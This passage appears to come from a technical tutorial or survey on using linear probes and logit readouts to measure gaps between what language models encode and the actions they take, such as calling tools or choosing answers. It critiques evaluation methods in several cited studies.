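- Divide the other 80% into five folds. For each of the 40 combinations of layer and penalty, fit the probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, rotating through all five.
- Refit the combination with the best average AUC on the full 80%, and score it once on the outer test set.
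- Repeat with 50 random outer splits and average the results.

The average of 0.881 describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any fixed layer. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, as one would expect when the layers are almost equally good. In a separate sweep, the cross-validated AUC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. Layers 29 and 30 are at the shallow end of the range that Di Cicco saved, so an earlier layer might have done slightly better.

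Anything estimated from the data has to be estimated on the training folds alone, including the means and standard deviations, the cut-off for an MCC, and which end of the score counts as "needed". Flipping the sign of Nemotron's scores after seeing an AUC of 0.3 would turn it into 0.7, but that would use the test set to choose the direction. Heidari and colleagues had calibrated the direction on other benchmarks, where it was the opposite.

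Another solution is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker chose one a little under halfway through each model. One of their probes predicted, from the end of the prompt, whether any of six answers to a factual question would be correct. Its AUC at that layer was 0.915 to 0.945, at most 0.006 below the best layer in their sweep. For most of the questions where none of the six answers was correct, the model said it didn't know, so this label partly records an action. For the other labels, they checked the effect of selection by choosing settings on one half of the held-out data and reporting results on the other half, which changed almost nothing. Selection matters less when the layers perform this similarly and the test set is large.

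Dong and colleagues' grid has 352 combinations of width and layer in a 32-layer model, so there is a greater risk that the best score is partly luck. They had a validation set, but they describe their results as test scores for the best settings, which doesn't make clear whether they chose those settings on the validation set or the test set.

### What prompt length explains

The number of tokens in the prompt predicted the test results on its own, with an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states and fitted the probe again. A separate straight line, fitted to the training tasks, predicted each of the 2,560 coordinates from the number of tokens, and Di Cicco subtracted this prediction from the training and test values. For example, if a coordinate averages 0.2 plus 0.001 per token, the line predicts 0.7 for a prompt of 500 tokens, so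 a value of 0.9 at that length becomes 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

| Input to the classifier | Mean AUC over 50 splits |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 ± 0.008 |
| Hidden state after removing prompt length | 0.842 ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 ± 0.014 |

A linear adjustment for length doesn't remove a nonlinear relationship, so the adjusted states could still contain some information about length. But three nonlinear models given only prompt length scored no higher than 0.657, so length can't account for most of the probe's success. Di Cicco didn't fit nonlinear models to the hidden states, so the study doesn't show whether they would beat the linear probe. Removing length may also discard relevant information if longer tasks are harder for the model.

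The margins of error in the table are too small because the 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. Averaging over the splits removes the variation from how the tasks were divided, but not the variation from which tasks are in the dataset. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.03 for 444 tasks, about four times the 0.008 in the table. The probe's lead over prompt length is far larger than either margin.

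Di Cicco stopped the model after 1,024 tokens, so some of the programs labeled as failures may be unfinished. A probe could then do well partly by predicting which replies will be long, and Dong and colleagues found that the state at the end of the prompt does predict the length of the reply. Adjusting for the length of the prompt wouldn't remove this problem.

### Keeping related items together

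Each programming task appears only once in Di Cicco's data, so an ordinary random split is safe. Other datasets contain near-copies. Sadeghi and Becker used about seven answers to each TruthfulQA question and put all of them on the same side of the split, so that the probe wasn't tested on questions used to train it.

How to group the items depends on the claim being tested. Splitting Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic set by question tests the probe on new numbers in familiar templates, whereas splitting it by template tests the probe on new kinds of calculation. The training and test tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* come from the same 15 environments, such as arithmetic or tracing code. The AUC was 0.83 to 0.96 within each difficulty level, so the probes did more than recognise the level. But these scores don't show how the probes would perform in a new environment. Transfer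 between prompts also needs its own test.

Confidence intervals should account for the same grouping by question. Sadeghi and Becker's 2,938 held-out answers belong to 409 questions. If the probe tends to do well or badly on all the answers to a question, treating those answers as independent makes the interval too narrow, by a factor of up to 2.7. The bootstrap should therefore resample questions and keep all the answers to each one. To compare two probes, it should use the same resampled questions for both, so that both are scored on the same mix of easy and hard questions. This interval treats the fitted probe as fixed, so it leaves out variation due to the choice of training set.

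### More dimensions than examples

Hidden states usually have more coordinates than there are training examples. Di Cicco fitted each probe to 355 tasks in 2,560 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training accuracy is therefore no evidence of what the states contain, and the probe has to be scored on new items.

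*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* joins the last-token states from all layers into one vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers of 4,096 numbers give 131,072 dimensions, with only 900 training tasks. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.93 on the 2,250 test tasks, so a probe can predict well with far more dimensions than training examples if the penalty is strong enough. Joining the layers also removes the need to choose one, but the resulting probe has no direction within a single layer to compare with the readout direction.

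Di Cicco used principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. This replaces the coordinates with combinations of them, ordered by how much they vary, and Di Cicco kept enough combinations to cover 95% of the variance. With 355 training tasks, at most 354 combinations can remain. The discarded combinations may contain information about the label. In the example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 5, nearly all the useful information was in the coordinate that varied less.

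The probe's direction is less reliable than its predictions. When there are more dimensions than examples, infinitely many sets of weights give identical scores on the training data, and the penalty selects one of them. Noise also pushes estimated directions apart, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Both problems could affect Cheng and colleagues' finding that the probes for tool need and for the tool call are nearly perpendicular, since they had about 570 training questions from TruthfulQA and 2,800 from arithmetic. Fitting the same probe to two separate halves of the training data shows how much of the angle is noise. If the two versions are far apart, a large angle between different probes is little evidence of a real difference.

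Very few examples may not be enough to estimate even a difference of means. Di Cicco also wanted to know whether hidden states predict when the model will repair a failed program, but only 14 programs passed after the first repair, which Di Cicco judged too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions.

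## Reading the action from the model's output

Researchers estimate what a model knows by fitting a classifier to labelled training examples. They can read its next action without fitting one, because the model scores every possible first token. They still have to decide which tokens stand for which action, and check that the first token commits the model to that action.

### Turning token scores into an action score

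Suppose a user asks whether 867 × 671 is greater than 500,000. The vocabulary holds several tokens for each possible answer. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and each usually has another version that starts with a space. The highest-scoring version depends on how the prompt ends, so researchers should run the tokenizer on that exact prompt before listing the action tokens. If the tokenizer splits an answer into several pieces, the first piece can be ambiguous because it may also begin unrelated words.

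A sampled reply starts with yes if it starts with any variant of yes, so the variants' probabilities add up. In terms of logits, the merged score is

*z*(yes) = log Σ e^(*z*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the variants. The merged score for no has the same form, and the merged margin is *m* = *z*(yes) − *z*(no). If the decoder may emit only the listed tokens, the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). Here is an invented example:

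| Token | Logit | Exponential | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 4.0 | 54.6 | 34% |
| "yes" | 3.5 | 33.1 | 20% |
| "No" | 4.2 | 66.7 | 41% |
| "no" | 2.0 | 7.4 | 5% |

The exponentiated logits sum to 87.7 for the two variants of yes and 74.1 for no. The merged margin, log(87.7/74.1) = 0.17, is the log-odds of yes when sampling from these tokens at temperature 1, so the model answers yes 54% of the time. Greedy decoding produces "No" because that single token has the highest logit. The sign of the margin between the best variants, 4.0 − 4.2 = −0.2, therefore matches the greedy answer. For sampling at any other temperature, the logits must be divided by that temperature before exponentiating.

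The same method works for more than two actions. The probability of each valid option is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all valid options, which is a softmax restricted to those options.

### The tool-call probability

For tool use, Cheng and colleagues turn the margin into a number between 0 and 1:

P(call) = *p*(T) / [*p*(T) + *p*(B)],

where T is the token that opens a tool call, B is the highest-scoring other token, and *p* is the ordinary softmax probability over the whole vocabulary. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so P(call) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) with *m* = *z*(T) − *z*(B). It equals 0.5 when the two logits are equal. Greedy decoding emits the highest-scoring token, so the model opens a tool call when P(call) is above 0.5 and starts with something else when it is below.

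P(call) compares the tool token only with the best other token, so it can overstate how often the model would call the tool when sampling. Suppose the tool token has a probability of 0.30, the best other token has 0.20, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.50. P(call) is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. A greedy decoder would open a tool call every time, but a decoder sampling at temperature 1 would start with one only 30% of the time. P(call) is never lower than *p*(T), because *p*(T) and *p*(B) add up to at most 1. For sampled behaviour, *p*(T) is the better score.

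### A decision from one forced token

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how good a model's decisions are when it makes them in a single token. They were trying to reproduce Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. Jev is available only through its maker's servers, so they built an equivalent from open-weight models.

Duan and colleagues use a plain-text prompt without a chat template. It gives the background, the instruction and the options, labelled (A), (B) and so on, and ends with "The correct answer is (". The opening bracket makes a bare capital letter the natural next token, which avoids most variants of the label. For long lists, the labels continue with AA and AB. Duan and colleagues keep only labels that are single tokens, which is enough for questions with up to 255 options, and apply the restricted softmax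 to the labels' logits.

On 10,938 multiple-choice and true/false questions in English and Chinese, Jev answered 78.4% correctly, and the first-token readout of Qwen3.8-27B came within a few points of that without further training. Qwen's ordinary output layer was already a good decision layer. In preliminary experiments, training only the output vectors of the labels barely changed its accuracy, and replacing them with a new decision layer lowered it by several points.

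When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its answers out, it scored 73.8% without reasoning and 79.5% with it. Duan and colleagues then trained the model to give, in its first token, the answer distribution it would reach after reasoning, which raised the single-token readout's score to 79.2%. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of hard exam-style questions, the training closed at most a quarter of the gap between the untrained readout and the reasoned answers. Weighing options seems to fit into one pass through the model much better than multi-step calculation does.

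An untrained readout can therefore be accurate, but its accuracy doesn't show that the readout matches what the same model would write. Duan and colleagues checked this only at the end of the reasoning, where the readout's top option agreed with Qwen3.8-27B's written answer in every case they examined. By then the reasoning has often named an option already, which makes agreement more likely.

### Forced answers and written replies

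Adding the token "The", with a logit of 7.0, to the earlier example of whether 867 × 671 exceeds 500,000 gives researchers four different things they could record as the model's action.

| Record | Result in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −0.2 (best variants) | Preference between the listed answers |
| Forced choice | "No" | The answer if the decoder may emit only listed tokens |
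| Free first token | "The" | What the decoder emits without restrictions |
| Parsed reply | Yes, from "The product is 581,757, so yes" | What the user receives |

The margin and the forced choice agree by construction. The parsed reply can differ from both, because the model works out the product only while writing the reply. A researcher who took the forced choice as the action might conclude that the model knows the correct answer but gives a wrong one, even though it answers correctly in ordinary use.

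The margin also does not reflect how likely the model is to emit any of the listed tokens. The exponentials of the four answer tokens sum to 161.8, while the exponential of "The" is 1,096.6. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, the answer tokens have 13% of the probability. If "The" were excluded and the exponentials of all other non-answer tokens summed to 18, the answer tokens would have 90%, but the margin would still be −0.2.

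How much probability the action tokens need depends on how lopsided the choice between them is. Let μ be their total probability and *s* the share of it that belongs to yes. If the model keeps to the answer it starts with, it says yes in between *s*μ and *s*μ + (1 − μ) of its sampled replies. It reaches the upper limit if every reply that starts with another token ends in yes. To guarantee that yes is the majority answer, *s*μ has to exceed 0.5. With a 90% share for yes, the action tokens need at least 56% of the probability, and with a 60% share they need 83%. In the example they hold 13%, so no margin could guarantee the majority answer. Under greedy decoding, the margin doesn't guarantee either answer if the highest-scoring token isn't an action token.

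It therefore makes sense to report μ for every prompt, generate full replies for at least a sample of prompts, and count how often the parsed action matches the sign of the margin. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, follow part of this practice when they ask a model multiple-choice questions about its surroundings. When they get scores through a remote service, they rescale the probabilities of the recognised answers to sum to 1, but record which answers were missing and how much probability was left out. In an extreme case, discussed again with shifted thresholds, an 8-billion-parameter model gives free-form replies that contain neither answer word.

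The two ways to force a choice aren't equivalent. Blocking every token except the allowed choices at the end of the prompt leaves the hidden state there unchanged, so a knowledge probe and the forced choice are read from the same state. Appending text such as "The correct answer is (" moves the decision to a later token with a different hidden state. A probe fitted at the original end of the prompt then reads a state that didn't directly produce the forced answer. Adding a separate question changes even more. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a yes/no question altered many of the tool decisions.

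Some actions, such as refusal, have no token of their own. A reply that starts with "I" may continue as "I can't help with that" or "I'd be glad to", so identifying a refusal requires parsing the reply, which introduces its own errors. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave each full reply to four safety classifiers and counted it as a refusal if at least three agreed that it was one. They counted a split vote as compliance.

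### What an action probe adds

Even when the model's logits are available, an action probe is useful where the logits at the end of the prompt don't directly give the action. The probe can predict an action that comes later in the reply, such as a tool call after an introductory sentence, because its training labels come from the parsed reply. It also works at earlier layers and tokens, where applying the output matrix often gives poor results. At each layer, the probe has a single direction that researchers can compare with the knowledge probe's direction.

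Cheng and colleagues fitted action probes the same way as their tool-need probes, changing only the label. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) reached 0.4 across broad regions of layers and tokens in nearly every model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they tested every combination of 80 layers and the last five tokens. The action probe reached 0.4 at 99% of these positions on arithmetic and 90% on TruthfulQA, compared with 86% and 40% for the tool-need probe. On factual questions in particular, the hidden states indicate much more clearly whether the model will search than whether it needs to.

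However, an action probe is a statistical fit to behaviour and makes mistakes that the model's own output layer doesn't make. Part of the reason is geometric. The model opens a tool call if the tool token beats every other token, so the final state *h* has to satisfy

[*w*(T) − *w*(*k*)]·*h* > 0 for every other token *k*.

Qwen3 has 151,669 tokens, so an action token ranks first only if its logit exceeds those of the 151,668 others. In practice only a few of these come close, but the boundary has a flat face for each of those few, while a linear probe's boundary is a single flat surface. Even with one rival token, a probe fitted to a few thousand examples would only approximate the readout direction.

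An action probe can also learn a feature that only correlates with the action. If a model calls the calculator for nearly all long expressions, a probe could predict most calls from length alone, and would then miss the calls the model makes for short ones. Treating the probe's prediction as the action would make these errors look like the model's behaviour. Suppose the model's action always matches what it knows, and that a knowledge probe and an action probe are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The two probes would still disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of prompts. Measuring a knowledge-action gap therefore requires the action the model actually takes. The action probe is better suited to studying when and where that action becomes predictable.

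Okcu and colleagues found that such a fit can be loose. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate text-based grids one cell at a time, and used its hidden states to fit the value it seems to place on each cell. In a grid with four rooms, this predicted the model's own moves with 45.4% accuracy. When they changed the labels to the best available moves and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose to 96.0%, so the hidden states and fitting procedure could clearly support accurate prediction. Their fit is more constrained than an ordinary action probe because it has to explain every move by the value of the cell that move leads to.

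### Models that reason before acting

A reasoning model's first token only starts its chain of thought, so the logits there carry almost no information about the eventual action. One solution is to read the logits where the reasoning ends. A researcher who wants to know what the model would do at the end of the prompt can instead force an answer there or fit a probe that predicts the later action.

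#### Forcing an action before the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show how misleading a forced answer can be. They had Qwen3-8B read the transcript of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. Speaking up was right at only about 13% of the decision points in their dataset. When the model should have stayed silent, it spoke 98.9% of the time with reasoning turned off and 23.2% of the time with reasoning on. The model's actions in the two modes must therefore have differed in at least 75.7% of those cases. Reasoning also raised the share of useful interventions that the model missed from 2.6% to 57.9%.

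The evaluation had only 400 examples, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Reading the first token would suggest that this model nearly always interrupts, which it doesn't do when it reasons. Turning reasoning off has far less effect in other tasks. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each request with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of the requests, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful.

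Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at up to 80 points in each chain of thought in their main grid, which has walls, a key and a locked door. At each point they appended a fixed text to force an answer and applied a softmax to the logits of left, right, up and down. Before any reasoning, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a uniform guess. In the last quarter of the reasoning the average was 0.92, and at the final point the forced move matched the emitted one in all 1,276 decisions.

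Even the 0.34 partly reflects a fixed preference. The initial probability of the move eventually made averaged 0.66 for moves to the right, 0.37 for left, and 0.14 each for up and down. The initial scores do contain some information about the coming move, because these four averages add up to 1.31. They would add up to 1 if the scores were unrelated to the move, since the four probabilities always do, and to 4 if the scores showed complete certainty about every move.

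The preferred move settled about halfway through the typical chain of thought, after six changes on average. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference still had a 9% chance of changing again before the end. For decisions like these, a forced choice at the end of the prompt is a poor substitute for the action the model takes after reasoning.

#### Predicting the action before the reasoning

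Fitted probes give different results. Esakkiraja and colleagues let two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, and recorded what each did after its chain of thought. They then fitted logistic probes to hidden states from before, during and after the reasoning. One of their two benchmarks, When2Call, has questions where the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or decline. The other combines simple tool requests with requests that none of the available tools can handle.

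Just before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Its yes/no predictions at that point matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. The later probe was nearly always right about the action, so this agreement rate is a better guide to the early probe's accuracy than the AUC, which doesn't measure the percentage of correct predictions.

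The AUC fell noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to almost 1 by the end. The dip may simply reflect differences in wording rather than the model reconsidering. At the end of the prompt, every example is at the same token of the template. A little later, each example is in the middle of a different sentence, and the hidden states vary with the words. This makes any probe's task harder, even if the model's tendency to call a tool is unchanged. The recovery is also weak evidence about hidden decisions, since by the end the model may have written outright what it is going to do.

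Ri and colleagues found the same pattern for refusals in four models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. Using 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, they fitted logistic probes to the final-layer state at the first token of the reasoning, one position after the prompt end. The probes predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal, with AUCs of 0.840 to 0.948. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on refusals and on compliant replies, was 0.763 to 0.878. With harmful and harmless requests pooled, the AUC was 0.897 to 0.971, though a probe can score higher there just by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

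As a control, Ri and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to the text of the first reasoning token. On the pooled requests, its AUC was close to 0.5 for three models and 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b. This rules out the possibility that the emitted word reveals the outcome, but the classifier was unlikely to predict well because many chains of thought open with the same few words. The control also doesn't test whether the wording of the request is enough to predict the outcome. In a separate test at 20 positions across the request, the probes were weak until close to the end, which fits a signal that depends on the whole request.

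Esakkiraja and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models encode an action before they deliberate. Their probes show that the action is predictable, but a probe can predict an action that the model has not yet decided on. For example, if a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, most sensible chains of thought will end without a tool call, and a probe can predict this from the model's representation of the mismatch. Their steering experiments test cause and effect, so they bear more directly on whether the early state influences the action.

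These actions may have been so much easier to predict than the moves in the grid because whether a tool suits a request is often clear once the model has read both, while finding a route around walls to a key and then a door takes several steps. The methods also differ, since Okcu and colleagues used the model's own output scores. A fitted probe might have found more about the coming move in the same states. Mendi and Bent used probes and found that the decision to speak became decodable during the reasoning. In a version of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned to answer directly, it was already decodable at the prompt. The model's training and the mode it runs in therefore affect how early an action becomes readable.

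## Measuring how often knowledge and action agree

Once researchers have a knowledge label and a recorded action for every question, a table with four cells shows how often the two match. These are Cheng and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic:

| | Called the calculator | Answered directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed the calculator | 438 | 140 | 578 |
| Didn't need it | 1,526 | 1,896 | 3,422 |
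| Total | 1,964 | 2,036 | 4,000 |

The mismatch rate, the share of questions where the label and the action conflict, is (140 + 1,526)/4,000 = 41.7%. The MCC, as calculated earlier, is about 0.22. Neither measure uses a probe, so probe noise can't affect them.

### Mismatch rates and the MCC

The mismatch rate counts missed calls and needless calls equally. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, 92% of the mismatches are needless calls, which take time but don't usually make the answer wrong. A missed call is riskier, but a question is labeled "needed" if the model fails even one of ten runs, so it may still get many of the 140 questions with that label right. The MCC doesn't separate the two errors either, so it helps to report the call rates too. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the questions that needed it and 45% of those that didn't.

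Both measures also depend on how often the model calls the tool overall. Even if Qwen3-8B's 1,964 calls had covered all 578 questions that needed one, 1,386 calls would still have been needless, giving a mismatch rate of 34.7% and an MCC of 0.42. Most of the 41.7% therefore comes from the model calling the tool too often, rather than from calling it on the wrong questions. The threshold offset, covered in the next section, measures that tendency.

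The table below gives the same measures for all four models. The call rates and MCCs follow from Cheng and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Dataset | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 42% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 27% | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54% | −0.07 |
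| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 32% | 18% | 31% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 40% | 34% | 42% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 43% | 21% | 31% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 26% | 17% | 33% | 0.10 |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-4B has a much lower mismatch rate than Qwen3-8B but also a lower MCC. The 4B model calls the calculator less often, and most questions don't need it, so it matches the label more often without being better at identifying which questions need the tool. In all eight rows except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, a model that never called the tool would have had a lower mismatch rate than the real one.

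Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on questions it could solve alone than on those it couldn't. Its MCC of −0.07 is too far from zero to be chance with 4,000 questions. Qwen3-4B's MCC of 0.06 on TruthfulQA could be chance, since it comes from only 817 questions.

Differences of a few points between mismatch rates also depend on the labelling rule. Going from five labelling runs to fifteen raised the share of "needed" questions by 4.5 points for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA and by 13.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Each changed label turns a match into a mismatch or the reverse, so the mismatch rate could change by as much as that share did.

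### Attributing the mismatch to a stage

A mismatch can arise because the model's hidden state misrepresents whether it needs the tool, or because the state represents this correctly but the action doesn't follow it. Cheng and colleagues try to separate these cases by placing the tool-need probe's prediction, read from the last layer at the last token, between the label and the action.

Suppose a model needs the calculator for 867 × 671 but answers directly. If the probe predicts "needed", this counts as a probe-to-action error. If it predicts "not needed", this counts as a label-to-probe error, because the action matched the probe's wrong prediction. If the probe predicts "not needed" but the model calls the calculator anyway, the two errors cancel and the question doesn't count as a mismatch.

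Cheng and colleagues traced Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both datasets. In all four cases, probe-to-action errors were by far the largest group. They conclude that the models' main problem is turning knowledge into action, rather than recognising when they need a tool.

The probe has only two possible predictions, so when the label and the action differ, its prediction must match one of them. The share of mismatches attributed to the probe-to-action stage is therefore just the probe's accuracy on the mismatched questions. Any probe that is usually right will make this stage look responsible for most mismatches, unless the probe's errors are concentrated on those questions.

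Even a probe that uses no information from the model can produce this result. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, a probe that predicts "not needed" for every question would be right about all 1,526 needless calls and wrong about all 140 missed calls, so 92% of the mismatches would be attributed to the probe-to-action stage.

The probe's error rate on questions left out of training gives a firmer estimate. Cheng and colleagues later forced each model to follow the probe on such questions, so the remaining mismatch was the probe's own error rate. Label-to-probe mismatches can't outnumber probe errors, which sets a minimum for the probe-to-action share. The table assumes that this probe performs like the one used for the tracing.

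| Model and dataset | Mismatch | Probe error | Minimum probe-to-action share | Share from always predicting "not needed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% | 48% |

On arithmetic, the probe-to-action stage accounts for most of the mismatch even if every probe error falls on a mismatched question. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is the most convincing because always predicting "not needed" would give only 22%. For Qwen3-8B, the high share mostly reflects how many of its mismatches are needless calls. On TruthfulQA, the minimum share is below half for both models, but the true shares are probably higher. If the probe were equally accurate on matched and mismatched questions, they would be 80% for Qwen3-8B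 and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, if the probe and the action both respond to how hard a question looks, they would tend to go wrong on the same questions, which would lower these shares.

Reporting the probe's accuracy separately for missed calls and needless calls would be much more informative than a combined share, because it would reveal a probe that always gives the same prediction. Such a probe would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

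### When the traced questions include training questions

Cheng and colleagues fitted the probe to 70% of the questions. They say they traced each sample and do not mention excluding the training questions. If they included those questions, label-to-probe errors would look rarer than they are.

The effect could be large. The TruthfulQA probe for Qwen3-8B had far more weights than training questions and no penalty on large weights, so it could fit those questions perfectly. With no errors on them and 19.9% errors on the remaining 30% of questions, its error rate over the whole dataset would be 0.3 × 19.9% = 6.0%. The label-to-probe group would then be small even if the hidden states represented tool need poorly.

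The same problem affects a second finding. Cheng and colleagues plotted the probe's estimated probability against P(call) for all samples and found many mismatches where the probe's estimate was close to 0 or 1. They conclude that uncertainty about tool need doesn't explain the mismatch. But when a logistic probe has no regularization penalty and can separate its training examples perfectly, further training keeps pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Its probabilities may then be just as extreme on new questions that it gets wrong.

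Researchers could run a better test by taking only held-out questions where the probe's probability is above 0.95 or below 0.05 and counting how often the probe is right. If it is right on 98% of them and the model's action conflicts with the label on 35%, at least 33% of these questions have a probe-to-action error. That would be good evidence that models fail to act on a clear signal.

### How probe errors create an apparent gap

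Probe errors alone create disagreement between the probe and the action, as in the earlier example of two imperfect probes. Some studies count every such disagreement as a knowledge-action gap. If the model always acts on what it knows and the probe is wrong on 20% of the questions, this method gives an apparent gap of 20%.

More generally, let *g* be the share of questions where the action departs from what the model knows, and let ε be the probe's error rate. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probe and the action disagree on a share

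*D* = *g*(1 − ε) + (1 − *g*)ε.

With ε = 20%, a true gap of 10% appears as 26% and a true gap of 30% appears as 38%. Solving for the true gap gives *g* = (*D* − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where *D* is the measured gap, so a measured gap of 26% corresponds to a true gap of 10%. Without independence, a measured gap of 26% is compatible with any true gap between 6% and 46%.

This correction needs the probe's error rate relative to what the model knows, but researchers can measure that rate only relative to the label. The split-half check for angles between probes also helps here. If two knowledge probes fitted to separate halves of the training data disagree on 15% of the test questions, an 18% disagreement between a probe and the action is weak evidence of a gap between knowledge and action. The check doesn't detect errors that both probes share.

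The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure the model's knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it needed a calculator before letting it answer, its reply and its later action conflicted on 2.1% of the arithmetic questions, much less often than when they used the probe. The model tends to stay consistent with its own reply, and the lack of probe noise may also help explain the difference.

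### Comparing answers to multiple-choice questions

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the option the knowledge probe predicts is correct with the option the model chooses. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) did this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 11 datasets. Their knowledge probe is a linear classifier with one output per option, fitted to the state at the last prompt token. They fitted a second probe, the action probe, to predict the model's choice. From the layers where the action probe's accuracy was above 85%, they used the one where the knowledge probe was most accurate on validation questions.

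They report three measures:

- The accuracy gain is the probe's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points.
- Agreement is the share of questions where the probe and the model give the highest probability to the same option.
- The KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If the model gives option *i* a probability of *p*(*i*) and the probe gives it *q*(*i*), the divergence is Σ *p*(*i*) log[*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)], averaged over the questions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

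Models often favour particular option letters or positions, which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the question. Park and colleagues therefore presented each question with its options in several orders. They also tried 32 prompt formats on the validation set and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly.

These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The BBQ-Age dataset tests for age stereotypes, and MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge contain exam-style questions, mostly about science.

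| Dataset | Options | Model accuracy | Accuracy gain | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 0.86 |
| BBQ-Age | 3 | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 0.68 |
| MMLU STEM | 4 | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 0.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 90.9% | +0.0 | 98.5% | 0.55 |

On ARC-Challenge, the probe and the model almost always choose the same option, and the probe is no more accurate than the model. On TruthfulQA, they disagree on 38.2% of the questions, and the probe is 21.3 points more accurate. The probe must therefore be right where the model is wrong on at least 21.3% of the questions, which is more than half of the disagreements.

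Agreement on GSM8K is about the same as on TruthfulQA, but the accuracy gain is only 2.5 points. Here the probe and the model could each be right on many questions the other gets wrong, or they could often choose different wrong options, so low agreement alone doesn't show that a model fails to use correct answers it has encoded.

Some agreement also follows from accuracy alone. If the probe's errors were independent of the model's, and wrong options were equally likely, the probe and the model would agree on about 50% of TruthfulQA questions, 33% of GSM8K questions and 83% of ARC-Challenge questions. Compared with these baselines, the two are more closely related on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA.

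The KL divergence can be higher when the model and the probe agree on the top option than when they disagree. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the probe gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. They agree on the top option, but the divergence is 0.23. If the model gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 and the probe gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, their top options differ, but the divergence is 0.03.

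Park and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B also show that divergence can be higher where agreement is higher. On a set of logic puzzles, the divergence was 0.23 and agreement was 62.1%. On MMLU STEM, the divergence was 0.32 and agreement was 91.1%. Both datasets have four options, so the numbers are comparable. A high divergence may just mean that the model is more confident than the probe. For example, if the probe gives an option a probability of 0.58 and the model is almost certain of it, the divergence is about 0.55, which is the average for Qwen on ARC-Challenge.

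Across both models and all 11 datasets, the accuracy gain was positive in 18 of 22 cases and ranged from −0.6 to +29.3 points. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age, while most gains on the exam-style datasets were too small to matter. Park and colleagues also tested two sizes of Qwen3 on TruthfulQA. Agreement was 60.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 76.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The probe was still 14.2 points more accurate than the larger model.

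### The probe's extra training

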